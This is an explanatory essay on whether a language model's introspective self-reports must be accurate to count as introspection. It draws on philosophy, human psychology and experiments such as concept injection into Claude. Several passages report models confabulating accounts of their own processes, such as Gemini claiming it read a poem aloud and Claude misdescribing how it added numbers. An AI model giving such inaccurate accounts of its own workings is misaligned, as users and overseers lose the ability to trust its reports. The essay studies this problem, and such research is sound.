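# The accuracy requirement for language model introspection

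## What would make a language model's self-report accurate?

Philosophers use "introspection" to mean a way of learning about one's own ongoing or very recent mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds that not every such way counts, because few would say that people introspect when they discover they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce self-reports, which are statements about their own states, processes or dispositions. For example, a model usually gives a fluent answer when a user asks how it solved a sum or whether it is sure. Many self-reports are false, and researchers disagree about whether a self-report must be correct to count as introspection.

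Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a plainly false self-report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini produced six lines in rhyming couplets, followed by a six-step account of its process, from brainstorming to revision. The revision step included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right. Gemini had no way to read its output aloud before the user saw it. Some later models write out reasoning before they answer, which might give the claim about adjusting the wording some basis, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did not do this.

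Other parts of the account are harder to judge. The statement that Gemini began by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants could, on a charitable reading, describe activity inside the model that represents those characteristics. The rhyme in the opening couplet did influence the later rhymes. Comșa and Shanahan allow both readings but do not consider the account introspective. Gemini's training data contain many human descriptions of writing and reflecting, and imitation of these is by far the most likely source of the six steps. This is usually called confabulation, which means giving a sincere-sounding account of one's own states or reasons that does not draw on the states it describes.

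### How a model comes to describe itself

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The system draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, then train it further on questions and instructions. The model answers questions because answers are likely continuations of questions.

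A language model answers a question about itself the same way it answers any other question, by generating a continuation of the text. This procedure neither guarantees nor rules out that the continuation will depend on what is happening inside the network.

A language model's internal state is mainly its pattern of activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes from the text it is given. These change with the text, unlike the model's billions of parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers that each pass on 5,120 numbers for every token. That is more than 300,000 numbers per token, not counting the intermediate steps within each layer.

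Some of a model's activations represent words it has not yet written. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave one of the company's models a first line ending in "grab it" and found the rhyme "rabbit" represented in the activations before the second line began. When they subtracted that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used simpler tools and found similar planning in 23 open models, where changing the activations at the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second.

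Neither group studied the Gemini model that wrote about elephants, but their results mean that a language model's poem can come from a series of steps inside the network, and that a report of those steps could be accurate. For example, "I settled on the rhyme before I wrote the line" would be true of some of the poems they studied.

### Ground truth

Judging whether a self-report is true requires ground truth, an independent measure of the state reported. This is seldom available for people. Early experimental psychologists relied on trained observers who described their own experience. They reached agreement on some matters, such as the limits of the senses, but never on others, such as whether thought can occur without imagery, because the observers contradicted one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviorists were citing such disputes by the 1910s as a reason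 to give up the method.

Experimenters can record every number a language model computes, and some facts about those numbers need no interpretation. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, studies models whose layers each contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The question "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the word 'cat'?" has an exact answer, which in one of the models is a number out of 256, and the conversation does not show it. The probability that the model gave to the word that came next also has an exact value. Geiping argues that ordinary training never shows a model these facts, so the model cannot report them accurately unless someone trains it to. When Geiping did this, the models learned to answer most types of question, but they never learned, for instance, to state what share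 of the routing weight went to the leading expert.

Experimenters can also create the state they ask about. Rubin and colleagues had OLMo read nine numbered sentences and altered the activations on one of them without changing its words. They then asked the model which sentence had changed, already knowing the correct answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) extends this approach to content through concept injection. The experimenter adds the activation pattern for a known concept, such as "dust", and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instilled preferences by training models to choose products for fictitious characters. Each character had randomly generated weights on five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The researchers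 could then compare the weights a model reported with the weights inferred from its choices.

All this puts researchers in a better position than any psychologist with a human subject, but they can have the activations without knowing what they mean. To detect a state such as an emotion, researchers typically train a probe, a small classifier that reads the state off the activations. Geiping objects that a probe is itself an interpretation fitted to data. If a report and a probe disagree, the probe may be wrong.

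A probe can also find information that the model's answers do not reflect. Early in OLMo's training, Rubin and colleagues identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time with a simple probe, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing among nine options. After the rest of pretraining and some further training, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time.

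### Where true and false reports come from

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got 95. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the network, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Claude's explanation was therefore false. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. Their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the evidence is incomplete, but it is far more than we have for the elephant poem, where we can tell the claim is false only because it is impossible.

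A report can also be true for reasons that have little to do with the state it describes. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the network design that nearly all such models share). The statement is correct, but the model makes it because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, suppose developers train a model to take risks, and the training also makes it store the fact "I am risk-seeking". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that if the tendency to take risks somehow vanished, the model would still report it. They compare the model to a person who has read that people judge how common things are by how easily examples come to mind, and who correctly guesses that they are doing this themselves, without noticing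 it happening in their own mind.

Comșa and Shanahan's second case, after the elephant poem, is a true report that a model infers from its own earlier text. Temperature, which the user sets, controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model has no direct access to its value. Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature shaped the sentence, and the sentence supported the answer. The model was not always right, and even its correct answers relied on evidence available to anyone who could read the sentence.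 Comșa and Shanahan therefore accept these answers as a minimal form of introspection, but Lindsey's criteria would exclude them.

The remaining true reports depend on the state they describe through a path inside the network. Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, and the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before the pattern had left any trace in its output. Geiping trained models to report their own routing decisions. The training also changed many of those decisions, and where the correct answer changed, the models mostly gave the new one, whereas a model repeating a stored fact would have given the old one.

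A self-report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Grounding can be partial. When two experts were so close that rounding differences decided between them, Geiping's model named one of the two but could only guess which had been selected. Grounding can also apply to only part of an answer. In the capital-letters trial, Lindsey accepts that the model detected the concept and roughly identified it, but warns that its description of the thought as "overly intense" may be embellishment.

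### One report and the process behind it

So far, "accurate" has described single statements, which are either accurate or not. If the altered sentence was number four, the model's report is accurate only if it answered four. Reliability describes the process that produces the statements, and is the rate at which they are true under stated conditions.

In the nine-sentence test, OLMo could not tell the sentences apart early in its training, yet about one in nine of its answers was correct by chance. Later in training it was right nine times in ten, but it still made some errors. An observer can therefore learn very little about the process behind an answer from a single correct one, and a single error does not show that the process is unreliable.

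Reliability also depends on the test conditions. The finished OLMo model scored 89.6% when Rubin and colleagues altered its first layer, but 37.7% when they made an alteration of the same relative strength six layers later. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept on only about 20% of trials at the best settings, but it never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, so a "yes" from it deserved far more trust than a "no".

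A model can also be good at a task without reporting on it reliably. Atkinson and colleagues saved copies of one model at two points in its training on the characters' choices. The early copy's choices already followed the intended preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the preferences it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices revealed. In the late copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. To find out whether the good reports were also grounded, the researchers compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported well and 0.08 in models that reported badly. The modest overlap in the models that reported well suggests a shared cause but does not prove one.

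Reliability and grounding are also separate properties. The report "I am a transformer" is true every time, and a user can safely believe it, even though the model makes it without examining itself. Morris and Plunkett argue that grounding still matters because training cannot supply a stored fact for every situation, so reports that depend on the state itself are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar ones.

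Atkinson and colleagues count a self-report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded. Applied to each report separately, this rule awkwardly implies that the same mechanism introspects when its report is right and doesn't when its report is wrong. One could instead require reliability, meaning that the process is right most of the time, or more often than guessing would be. One could also drop the accuracy requirement and require only that the report depend on the state it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any causal process leading from a mental state to a separate judgment about it can go wrong, even if it is generally reliable.

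Gemini's claim to have read the elephant poem aloud does not count as introspection under any of these positions, so it cannot help us choose between them. Reports that depend on an internal state but describe it wrongly are harder to classify. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a case close to this. When experimenters push a model's activations in an emotional direction, the model's numerical rating of its own emotional state shifts as expected, so the rating depends on something inside the model. Yet the rating often follows the probe for some other state more closely than the probe for the state the model was asked about. Whether this is poor introspection or no introspection depends on what the definition requires.

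## Do current definitions of introspection require a correct report?

Some definitions of introspection require a correct report and others don't, and those that do differ in what must be correct. This is partly because some define when a single self-report is introspective, others when a process is, and others when a model is. Requiring a single report to be true rules out any report with a mistake, while a similar requirement on a process or a model can allow many mistakes.

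### Definitions that ask for a true description

Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection applies to individual reports and has two requirements. The report must accurately describe one of the model's internal states or mechanisms, and a causal process must connect that state or mechanism to the report. They call the definition lightweight because it doesn't require two traditional features of introspection: that people know their own minds directly, and that they know them in a way nobody else can.

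Their verdicts depend more on the causal link than on accuracy. They rejected Gemini's account of its elephant poem mainly because the account was probably imitation, not because part of it was false. Accuracy matters more in their temperature examples. They told Gemini that it had a temperature setting and asked whether it was high or low. At a low setting, the model correctly estimated "relatively low". At a high setting, it replied in garbled English that it did not directly have such a setting. Under the definition, only the first answer can be introspective.

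Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: "The model's description of its internal state must be accurate."
- Grounding: the description must depend causally on what it describes.
- Internality: this influence must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its own strange answers and works out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules does not meet this criterion.
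- Metacognitive representation: the model must register the fact about its own state before or while it reports it, and not merely turn the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Suppose experimenters stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the next word. The report is true and depends on the state, but the model may not have recognized anything about itself before it produced the word. Lindsey therefore tests whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because making one word more likely does not by itself produce a "yes". He regards this as only indirect evidence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the four criteria and counts each report as introspective "only if" it meets them all.

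*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that "cannot be derived (logically or inductively) from their training data alone". Facts are true, so a false report cannot express access to one. The paper's test explicitly requires accuracy. A model introspects a fact if it "correctly reports" the fact and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is unlikely to qualify even when GPT-4o writes it, because the training data or the prompt probably contains this information.

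The definition excludes knowledge that comes from training data but does not specify what the source must be. The facts also do not have to be about an internal state. Binder and colleagues asked models about their own behavior, for example whether their answer to a certain prompt would be an even or an odd number. They suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property from that answer, but the definition does not require this.

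The test is also unreliable when applied to a single fact. If two models guess "even" or "odd" at random, the first will be right and the second wrong a quarter of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore compared success rates over many questions, and credited GPT-4o with introspection even though it predicted its own behavior correctly only 49.4% of the time.

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) defines an introspective model rather than an introspective report. Such a model's descriptions of itself must accurately characterize its behavior or internal mechanisms, and do so better than another model could with the same resources. For example, a medical model that changes its diagnosis to please the user should say that the user's suggestion influenced it.

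Li also wants the causal link to run in both directions. If developers train the model to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them. A self-report can then become accurate because the model has changed to match it. This would be useful to anyone relying on the model, but it is quite different from the ordinary idea of finding out about one's own mind.

### A better method than an outsider has

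Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever, the fever has caused an accurate report, but nobody would call this introspection. The researchers also don't count it as introspection when a model infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it has written.

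One proposal defines introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states and is "more reliable than any process with equal or lower computational cost" that an outsider without special knowledge could use. A model would qualify if it could read its temperature from its own internal configuration while an outsider needed a probe that required much more computation. In the experiments reported with this proposal, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

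This definition sets no absolute level of accuracy. A process that is right 30% of the time qualifies if the best outside method using the same amount of compute is right 20% of the time, but a process that is right 95% of the time does not qualify if such a method can match it. Song and colleagues say that the process need not be perfectly reliable, so introspection can produce a false report, and a true report can come from something else.

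### Definitions with no accuracy condition

In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023) give the most permissive definition. They define introspection as any process by which a system "represents its own current mental states" in a way that makes the information available for "online behavioural control", meaning the regulation of what the system is doing now. For example, a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room. The definition requires neither a report nor a correct representation.

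Kammerer and Frankish list accuracy, along with speed and resource use, among the ways introspective systems could differ. They allow for systems that "radically mischaracterize the states they detect", and suggest that some of these errors might be useful. Two systems might both detect moods, with one classifying them as moods and the other as a kind of perception. Both count as introspective, because a system only has to represent something that is in fact a mental state and does not have to represent it as one.

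Kammerer and Frankish consider an argument that would rule out errors in introspection. According to this argument, only a system with genuine mental states can introspect, genuine mental states require conscious experience, and introspection presents conscious experiences as they are. They reject the last two steps and add that even if the argument succeeded, it would settle only how to use the word "introspection". They could rename their subject "introspection\*" and carry on. Anyone who objects to an accuracy requirement can reply in the same way. If "introspection" covers only correct cases, researchers still need a name for the process that produces both correct and incorrect ones.

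Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that Kammerer and Frankish's definition is too general to pick out anything worth studying. He invents "bistrospection", which is any process by which a system represents local restaurants so that it can use the information to control its behavior. Aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store are bistrospecting, and so is Stoljar when he looks up nearby restaurants on his phone. Learning about one case would teach us nothing about the other. Stoljar thinks the definition of introspection similarly groups together processes that have little in common.

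Requiring accuracy would exclude the aliens, but it would not answer this objection, because the remaining ways of correctly representing a restaurant would still have little in common. Stoljar instead requires that the states be conscious and that the process be "distinctive", meaning that it differs from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people's conscious states. Neither requirement is about accuracy. The first makes his version hard to apply to language models, since nobody knows whether they have conscious states. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" rather than "mental states" to avoid this problem.

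The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not offer a single definition. It gives three conditions that a process must meet to count as introspective in current philosophy:

- Mentality: it concerns mental events, states or processes, and not the outside world.
- First person: it concerns one's own mind and nobody else's.
- Temporal proximity: it concerns what is going on in one's mind now, or within a very short time of now.

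Many philosophers also require some or all of three more:

- Directness: the judgment does not rest on conclusions drawn from observing the world.
- Detection: the process picks up a state that already exists, and does not create it.
- Effort: it takes some special act of reflection, and does not run constantly and automatically.

None of the six conditions requires accuracy. The entry describes the mentality and first-person conditions in terms of a process that "generates, or is aimed at generating, knowledge, judgments, or beliefs". This allows for error, because judgments and beliefs can be false and a process aimed at knowledge can fail to produce it. The detection condition says that the judgment depends on the mental state "when all goes well", which implies that the process sometimes fails.

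These conditions are still strict. The first-person condition excludes a model guessing its temperature from a sentence it wrote, because the same method works on anyone's sentence. The temporal proximity condition is a problem for Binder and colleagues' questions about what a model would do in an imagined situation. The detection condition excludes Li's case, in which the model changes to fit its description.

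Some of the newest work on language models also defines introspection without mentioning accuracy. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two necessary conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, and it must come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. They argue that accurate reports cannot show that the second condition holds. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might detect interventions very reliably without representing the model's state as a state of the model.

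Singh and colleagues still use errors as evidence. When they gave models a prompt designed to make them obsessed with a concept, the models often wrongly reported that someone had tampered with their activations. Singh and colleagues concluded that the reports might reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning reasoning inside the network about how the model responds to inputs. This description also does not require the reasoning to reach the right answer.

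| Definition | What it defines | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | A report | The description of an internal state or mechanism |
| Lindsey | A response that demonstrates introspection | The description of some aspect of an internal state |
| Binder and colleagues | Access to a fact | The reported fact, which may concern behavior |
| Li | A model | Its descriptions of its behavior or mechanisms |
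| Song and colleagues | A process | More of its results than an equally cheap outside method gets right |
| Kammerer and Frankish | A process | Nothing |
| Stoljar | A process | Nothing |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | A process | Nothing |
| Singh and colleagues | How a report comes about | Nothing |

None of the definitions that treat introspection as a process requires every result to be true. This makes sense, because a process such as seeing or remembering can give a false result and still count as seeing or remembering.

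### How Lindsey can credit models that usually fail

Lindsey lists accuracy as his first criterion for introspective awareness. He writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", but still concludes that current models have some introspective awareness. Even Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, failed on about 80% of injection trials. If introspective awareness required a model to describe its internal states accurately, Opus 4.1 would seem to lack it.

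Lindsey resolves most of the tension in a footnote, which explains that his criteria are for judging whether a response demonstrates introspective awareness. A model could in principle introspect without its response showing it, as people who cannot speak or write presumably do. Introspecting therefore does not require an accurate report, though experimenters rely on such reports to recognize that a model has introspected. A model that can produce them at all has the capacity to introspect. Similarly, a person who forgets most phone numbers still has a memory, even though recalling a number wrongly does not count as remembering it.

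Experimenters have a good reason to require accuracy in a demonstration. If a model reports the wrong concept, its answer looks just like confabulation, even if it came from a real but faulty view of the internal state. Under Lindsey's criteria, such an answer doesn't count as a demonstration, but what produced it remains an open question. *A mechanistic study* goes further and treats a report as introspective "only if" it meets the criteria, which classifies the wrong answer as not introspective.

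A report can also be partly correct. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model says it detects an injected thought and then names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately in large open models. With injections at the most favorable layer, Llama 3.1 405B reported an injected thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 12.9%. In 50 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lederman and Mahowald count detection as introspection even when the model names the wrong concept.

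Lindsey's definition arguably allows a report that is correct only about the presence of something unusual, although his scoring does not. The definition requires a model to describe "some aspect of its internal state", and the presence of something unusual is one such aspect. An accuracy requirement therefore needs to specify which part of the report must be true.

### Three readings of the requirement

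"Introspection must be accurate" can mean that every introspective report is true, that the process behind the reports is reliable, or that the process can produce true reports under some conditions.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition and *A mechanistic study* require every introspective report to be true. This requirement excludes every false report, whatever its cause, including the finished OLMo model's occasional mistakes about which sentence had changed. It does not exclude lucky guesses, such as OLMo's correct answers early in its training, so it needs a further condition such as grounding. A stricter version would disqualify the whole process after a single error, which would exclude OLMo, Claude and GPT-4o.

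If the process only has to be reliable, all of OLMo's later answers can count as introspection, including the wrong ones, because they come from a process that is usually right. This fits the way people talk about other abilities, but it requires deciding what the process must be reliable at, and how reliable it must be. Suppose half of the trials contain an injection, and Claude Opus 4.1 detects and names a fifth of the injected concepts and never reports one that is absent. It would handle 60% of the trials correctly, while a model that always said "no" would manage 50%. Claude would be unreliable at finding injections, very reliable when it said it had found one, and only slightly better overall than the model that always said "no".

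OLMo did much worse when the experimenters altered a later layer, so a threshold of one half would count the same model as introspective in one test and not in the other. Song and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed threshold by comparing the model with an outsider. A definition that required only reliability would also count memorized statements such as "I am a transformer" as introspection.

The weakest reading requires only that the process can produce true reports under some conditions, and it best fits Lindsey's claims. Claude Opus 4.1 qualifies despite its many failures, as long as its successes depend on the injected state rather than luck. OLMo early in its training does not qualify, because it did no better than guessing. But "some conditions" can be very narrow. Lindsey's figure of about 20% comes from the best layer and injection strength, and a process that worked only at one artificial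 setting would also qualify. Saying that a model can introspect in this sense is therefore not very informative without specifying those conditions.

The strictest and weakest readings are compatible if the strictest applies to single reports and the weakest to models. A model can be able to introspect even if most of its self-reports don't show it. Neither reading establishes how reliable the model is, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to believe its next answer.

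A system that misdescribed its own states under all conditions would fail the accuracy requirement on every reading, even if its descriptions depended on those states and helped guide its behavior. Kammerer and Frankish would still call it introspective, and anyone who agrees with them has to reject the requirement entirely.

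## What do the errors of human introspection show about the requirement?

Definitions of introspection usually start from what people do, and people often make mistakes about their own minds. Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that introspection doesn't have to be accurate, while others have concluded, largely from the same evidence, that people who make these mistakes aren't introspecting at the time.

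### Accuracy as part of the concept

Descartes held that nobody who thinks "I am thinking" can doubt it, and he extended this to some other states, such as seeming to see something. Locke, Hume and many twentieth-century philosophers agreed that some judgments about one's own mind are immune to error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several versions of this idea. If P is a statement that ascribes a mental state to oneself, such as "I am in pain", three of them are:

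- Infallibility: if a person judges that P, then P cannot be false.
- Incorrigibility: if a person judges that P, nobody else can show that P is false.
- Self-intimation: if P is true, the person cannot fail to judge that P.

An infallible introspector never reports a state it isn't in, and one whose states are self-intimating never overlooks a state it is in. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 came much closer to infallibility than to self-intimation, since it missed most injected concepts but never reported one that was absent.

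An incorrigible judgment can still be false. Suppose someone considers carefully whether they are in severe pain and concludes that they are, although they look calm and a brain scan shows none of the usual activity. If the judgment is incorrigible, no observer can rationally reject it, even though it could be wrong. In 1970 the philosopher Richard Rorty called incorrigibility "the mark of the mental". On his view, the authority of self-reports is part of what it is to have a mind.

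Few philosophers now think people are infallible about their own minds in general. Those who still defend infallibility usually limit it to a small class of judgments and rely on the idea of containment.

### Why some thoughts are automatically true

A person cannot judge "I am thinking of an elephant" without thinking of an elephant, because the elephant is part of what they are judging. Making the judgment therefore makes it true. Tyler Burge developed this argument in 1988, writing that what one thinks is "thought and thought about in the same mental act".

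Other philosophers have tried to extend containment beyond thoughts. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that the brain state underlying a pain might be part of the larger brain state underlying the belief that one is in pain. David Chalmers argued that some beliefs about an experience, such as seeing red, partly consist of that experience. If beliefs are made of concepts, as many philosophers think, it is unclear how an experience could be part of one. Chalmers accepts that such a belief would also end when the experience did, so the person could not store it and reason from it later.

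Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, replies that infallibility is easy to achieve. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is true whenever anyone utters it, and nobody can falsely signal "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore. The thought "I am thinking of an elephant" is likewise true whether it results from careful reflection, a stroke or indigestion, so its truth is no evidence of the thinker's ability to find out what is in their mind. Some judgments of this kind are also guaranteed to be false, since anyone who judges "I am not thinking of an elephant" is thinking of one.

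Containment also covers very few of the judgments people want to make about themselves. It does not cover "I'm not angry" or "My mental image of the Taj Mahal is sharp in every detail". Even the elephant thought leaves open whether the person is picturing an elephant, saying the word silently or doing neither.

Many philosophers, apparently including Burge, would not call these self-fulfilling thoughts introspection, because the thoughts do not detect a state that already exists. Similarly, a language model that writes "I am writing about elephants" makes the sentence true by writing it, and does not need to inspect its activations to be right. Containment therefore gives perfect accuracy mainly in cases where there is no existing state to detect.

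### Mistakes about causes

Psychologists produced the best-known evidence of error by asking people why they had done something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

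In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent". The researchers expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make students think of the brand Tide. On average, pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

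Nisbett and Bellows (1977) compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Participants judged a supposed job applicant and then estimated how much various facts had influenced them. Being told they would meet the applicant strongly affected how flexible they thought the applicant was, but they denied this. They also said the applicant's spilling coffee had affected how sympathetic the applicant seemed, but it had not. Observers who only estimated how such facts would influence someone gave very similar estimates.

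Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences people. When those beliefs are right, the explanations are right too, but the researchers still do not count them as introspection. Such a report is accurate but not grounded, because the person would have said the same thing whatever the real cause was.

People can also report a state correctly without knowing how it came about. Bem and McConnell (1970) asked people to write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved toward the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these writers gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered their old opinions accurately. The writers knew their current opinion but did not know that it had changed.

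People sometimes give a false explanation seconds after making a choice. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph as the chosen one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, participants noticed only 28% of the switches. When they missed a switch, 13% of their explanations cited a feature that the rejected face had and the chosen one did not. One man said he had chosen the face in front of him "because I love blondes", although he had chosen a woman with dark hair.

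That 13% cannot describe the original choice. The researchers also found no systematic difference in confidence, emotion, detail or length between explanations of switched and genuine choices. This suggests that people make up some explanations of their genuine choices too, but we can't tell how many from this result.

Michael Gazzaniga's experiments give more direct evidence, because the experimenters caused the behavior that the patients explained. He studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When he showed the word "laugh" only to the right half, one patient laughed. The left half, which controls speech, had not received the word, but the patient readily explained the laughter by saying that the researchers' monthly visits were funny.

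Critics have disputed how much the studies of ordinary people prove. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes (1981)* argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating matching answers from participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access to their own minds. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, so a match is uninformative when both are right, though it is better evidence when both make the same mistake, as they did about the coffee. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that psychologists and philosophers now generally accept that people have at most a modest advantage over outsiders in knowing why they act.

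### Mistakes about current experience

Someone might not know why they chose a pair of socks but still know what the socks look like to them. Schwitzgebel argues that people also make large mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. His main examples are emotion, peripheral vision and thought.

His example of emotion comes from his own life. His wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely tries to find out whether he is angry, concludes that he isn't, and later decides she was right. He also asks readers whether joy always feels the same, and whether it is in the head or the body. He thinks most people can't answer these questions as easily as they could say how many wheels a car has.

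Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, replies that Schwitzgebel may not have been mistaken about his anger over the dishes. The anger might not have been conscious, or it might have begun only when his wife mentioned it. Ramm also suggests that people lack concepts for many feelings because such concepts are hard to teach. A teacher can point to something turquoise, but cannot reliably make a student feel tenderness. If so, people may notice an emotion without being able to describe it. The dishes example is weak evidence in any case, since nobody measured Schwitzgebel's anger independently.

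Peripheral vision offers firmer evidence. Many people say they see a wide area clearly at any moment, perhaps thirty degrees across or more, but sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel describes a test in which a person looks straight ahead while moving a playing card in from the side. Most people are surprised at how close to the center the card must be before they can identify it.

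This test measures what people can see, but their experience could be richer than that, because the brain might fill in detail. So Schwitzgebel also asks people to attend to the edge of their visual field while keeping their eyes still. Most then say that their experience is much less clear than they had thought. He suggests that they had been moving their eyes to each object they wondered about, finding it clear, and concluding that everything was clear at once. If their first judgment was right, then their second, more careful one was wrong, so introspection failed either way.

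Ramm thinks the first judgment may have been about normal vision, in which the eyes move several times a second. If so, the judgment could be true, and people would be wrong only if they meant what they see without moving their eyes. Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, accepts that people might be wrong to think they have all the detailed experiences at once, but argues that they are still right that it seems to them as if they do.

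Schwitzgebel's paper has an answer to this kind of defense. "It seems to me" can express an opinion, as in "It seems to me that the Democrats will lose", or describe an experience. People can hardly be wrong about what their opinion is, but they can be wrong about their experience. If Peels means that people think they see everything clearly, this is true but irrelevant. If he means that their experience really is clear throughout, he assumes what Schwitzgebel disputes.

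The third example concerns whether thinking involves an experience of its own, apart from mental images, silent speech and feelings. At a 2002 seminar in California, philosophers discussed this for a week and then voted 17 to 8 that it does. Schwitzgebel argues that if introspection were as reliable as vision, they should have agreed about this as easily as about the table in front of them.

The disagreement might be partly about words, since the philosophers could have meant different things by an "experience" of thinking. They might also have had different experiences, but Schwitzgebel doubts this because people's bodies and behavior vary much less than their reports. Or introspection might change the experience, so that each person correctly describes what they find when they look. But then people could learn little from introspection about their experience at other times, and they would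 be wrong whenever they decided that an earlier report had been mistaken.

### Which reports still deserve trust

Schwitzgebel accepts that people are rarely wrong about seeing a bright red object in front of them or feeling an intense pain. He argues that defenders of introspection unfairly favor their own view by considering only such easy cases. One could make the same objection to considering only hard cases.

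Bayne and Spener (2010) recommend trusting introspection more selectively. As Ramm reports, they think it would be perverse to doubt people's judgments that they are hungry, or that orange looks more like yellow than blue. Ramm argues that errors about experience come mostly from limits on attention, memory and concepts that also affect judgments about the outside world. For example, people can hold only about four items in working memory at once, whether they are looking at a scene or remembering it. People should therefore judge an experience most reliably when it is strong and stable, and when they pay attention to it and have suitable concepts. Jorge Morales also links accuracy to the strength of an experience, in a model based on signal detection theory.

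If Ramm is right, Schwitzgebel's examples do not show that people have a special faculty for introspection that works badly. The same limits make people miss obvious things in front of them. For example, viewers watching a basketball game can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, and nobody concludes from this that they weren't seeing.

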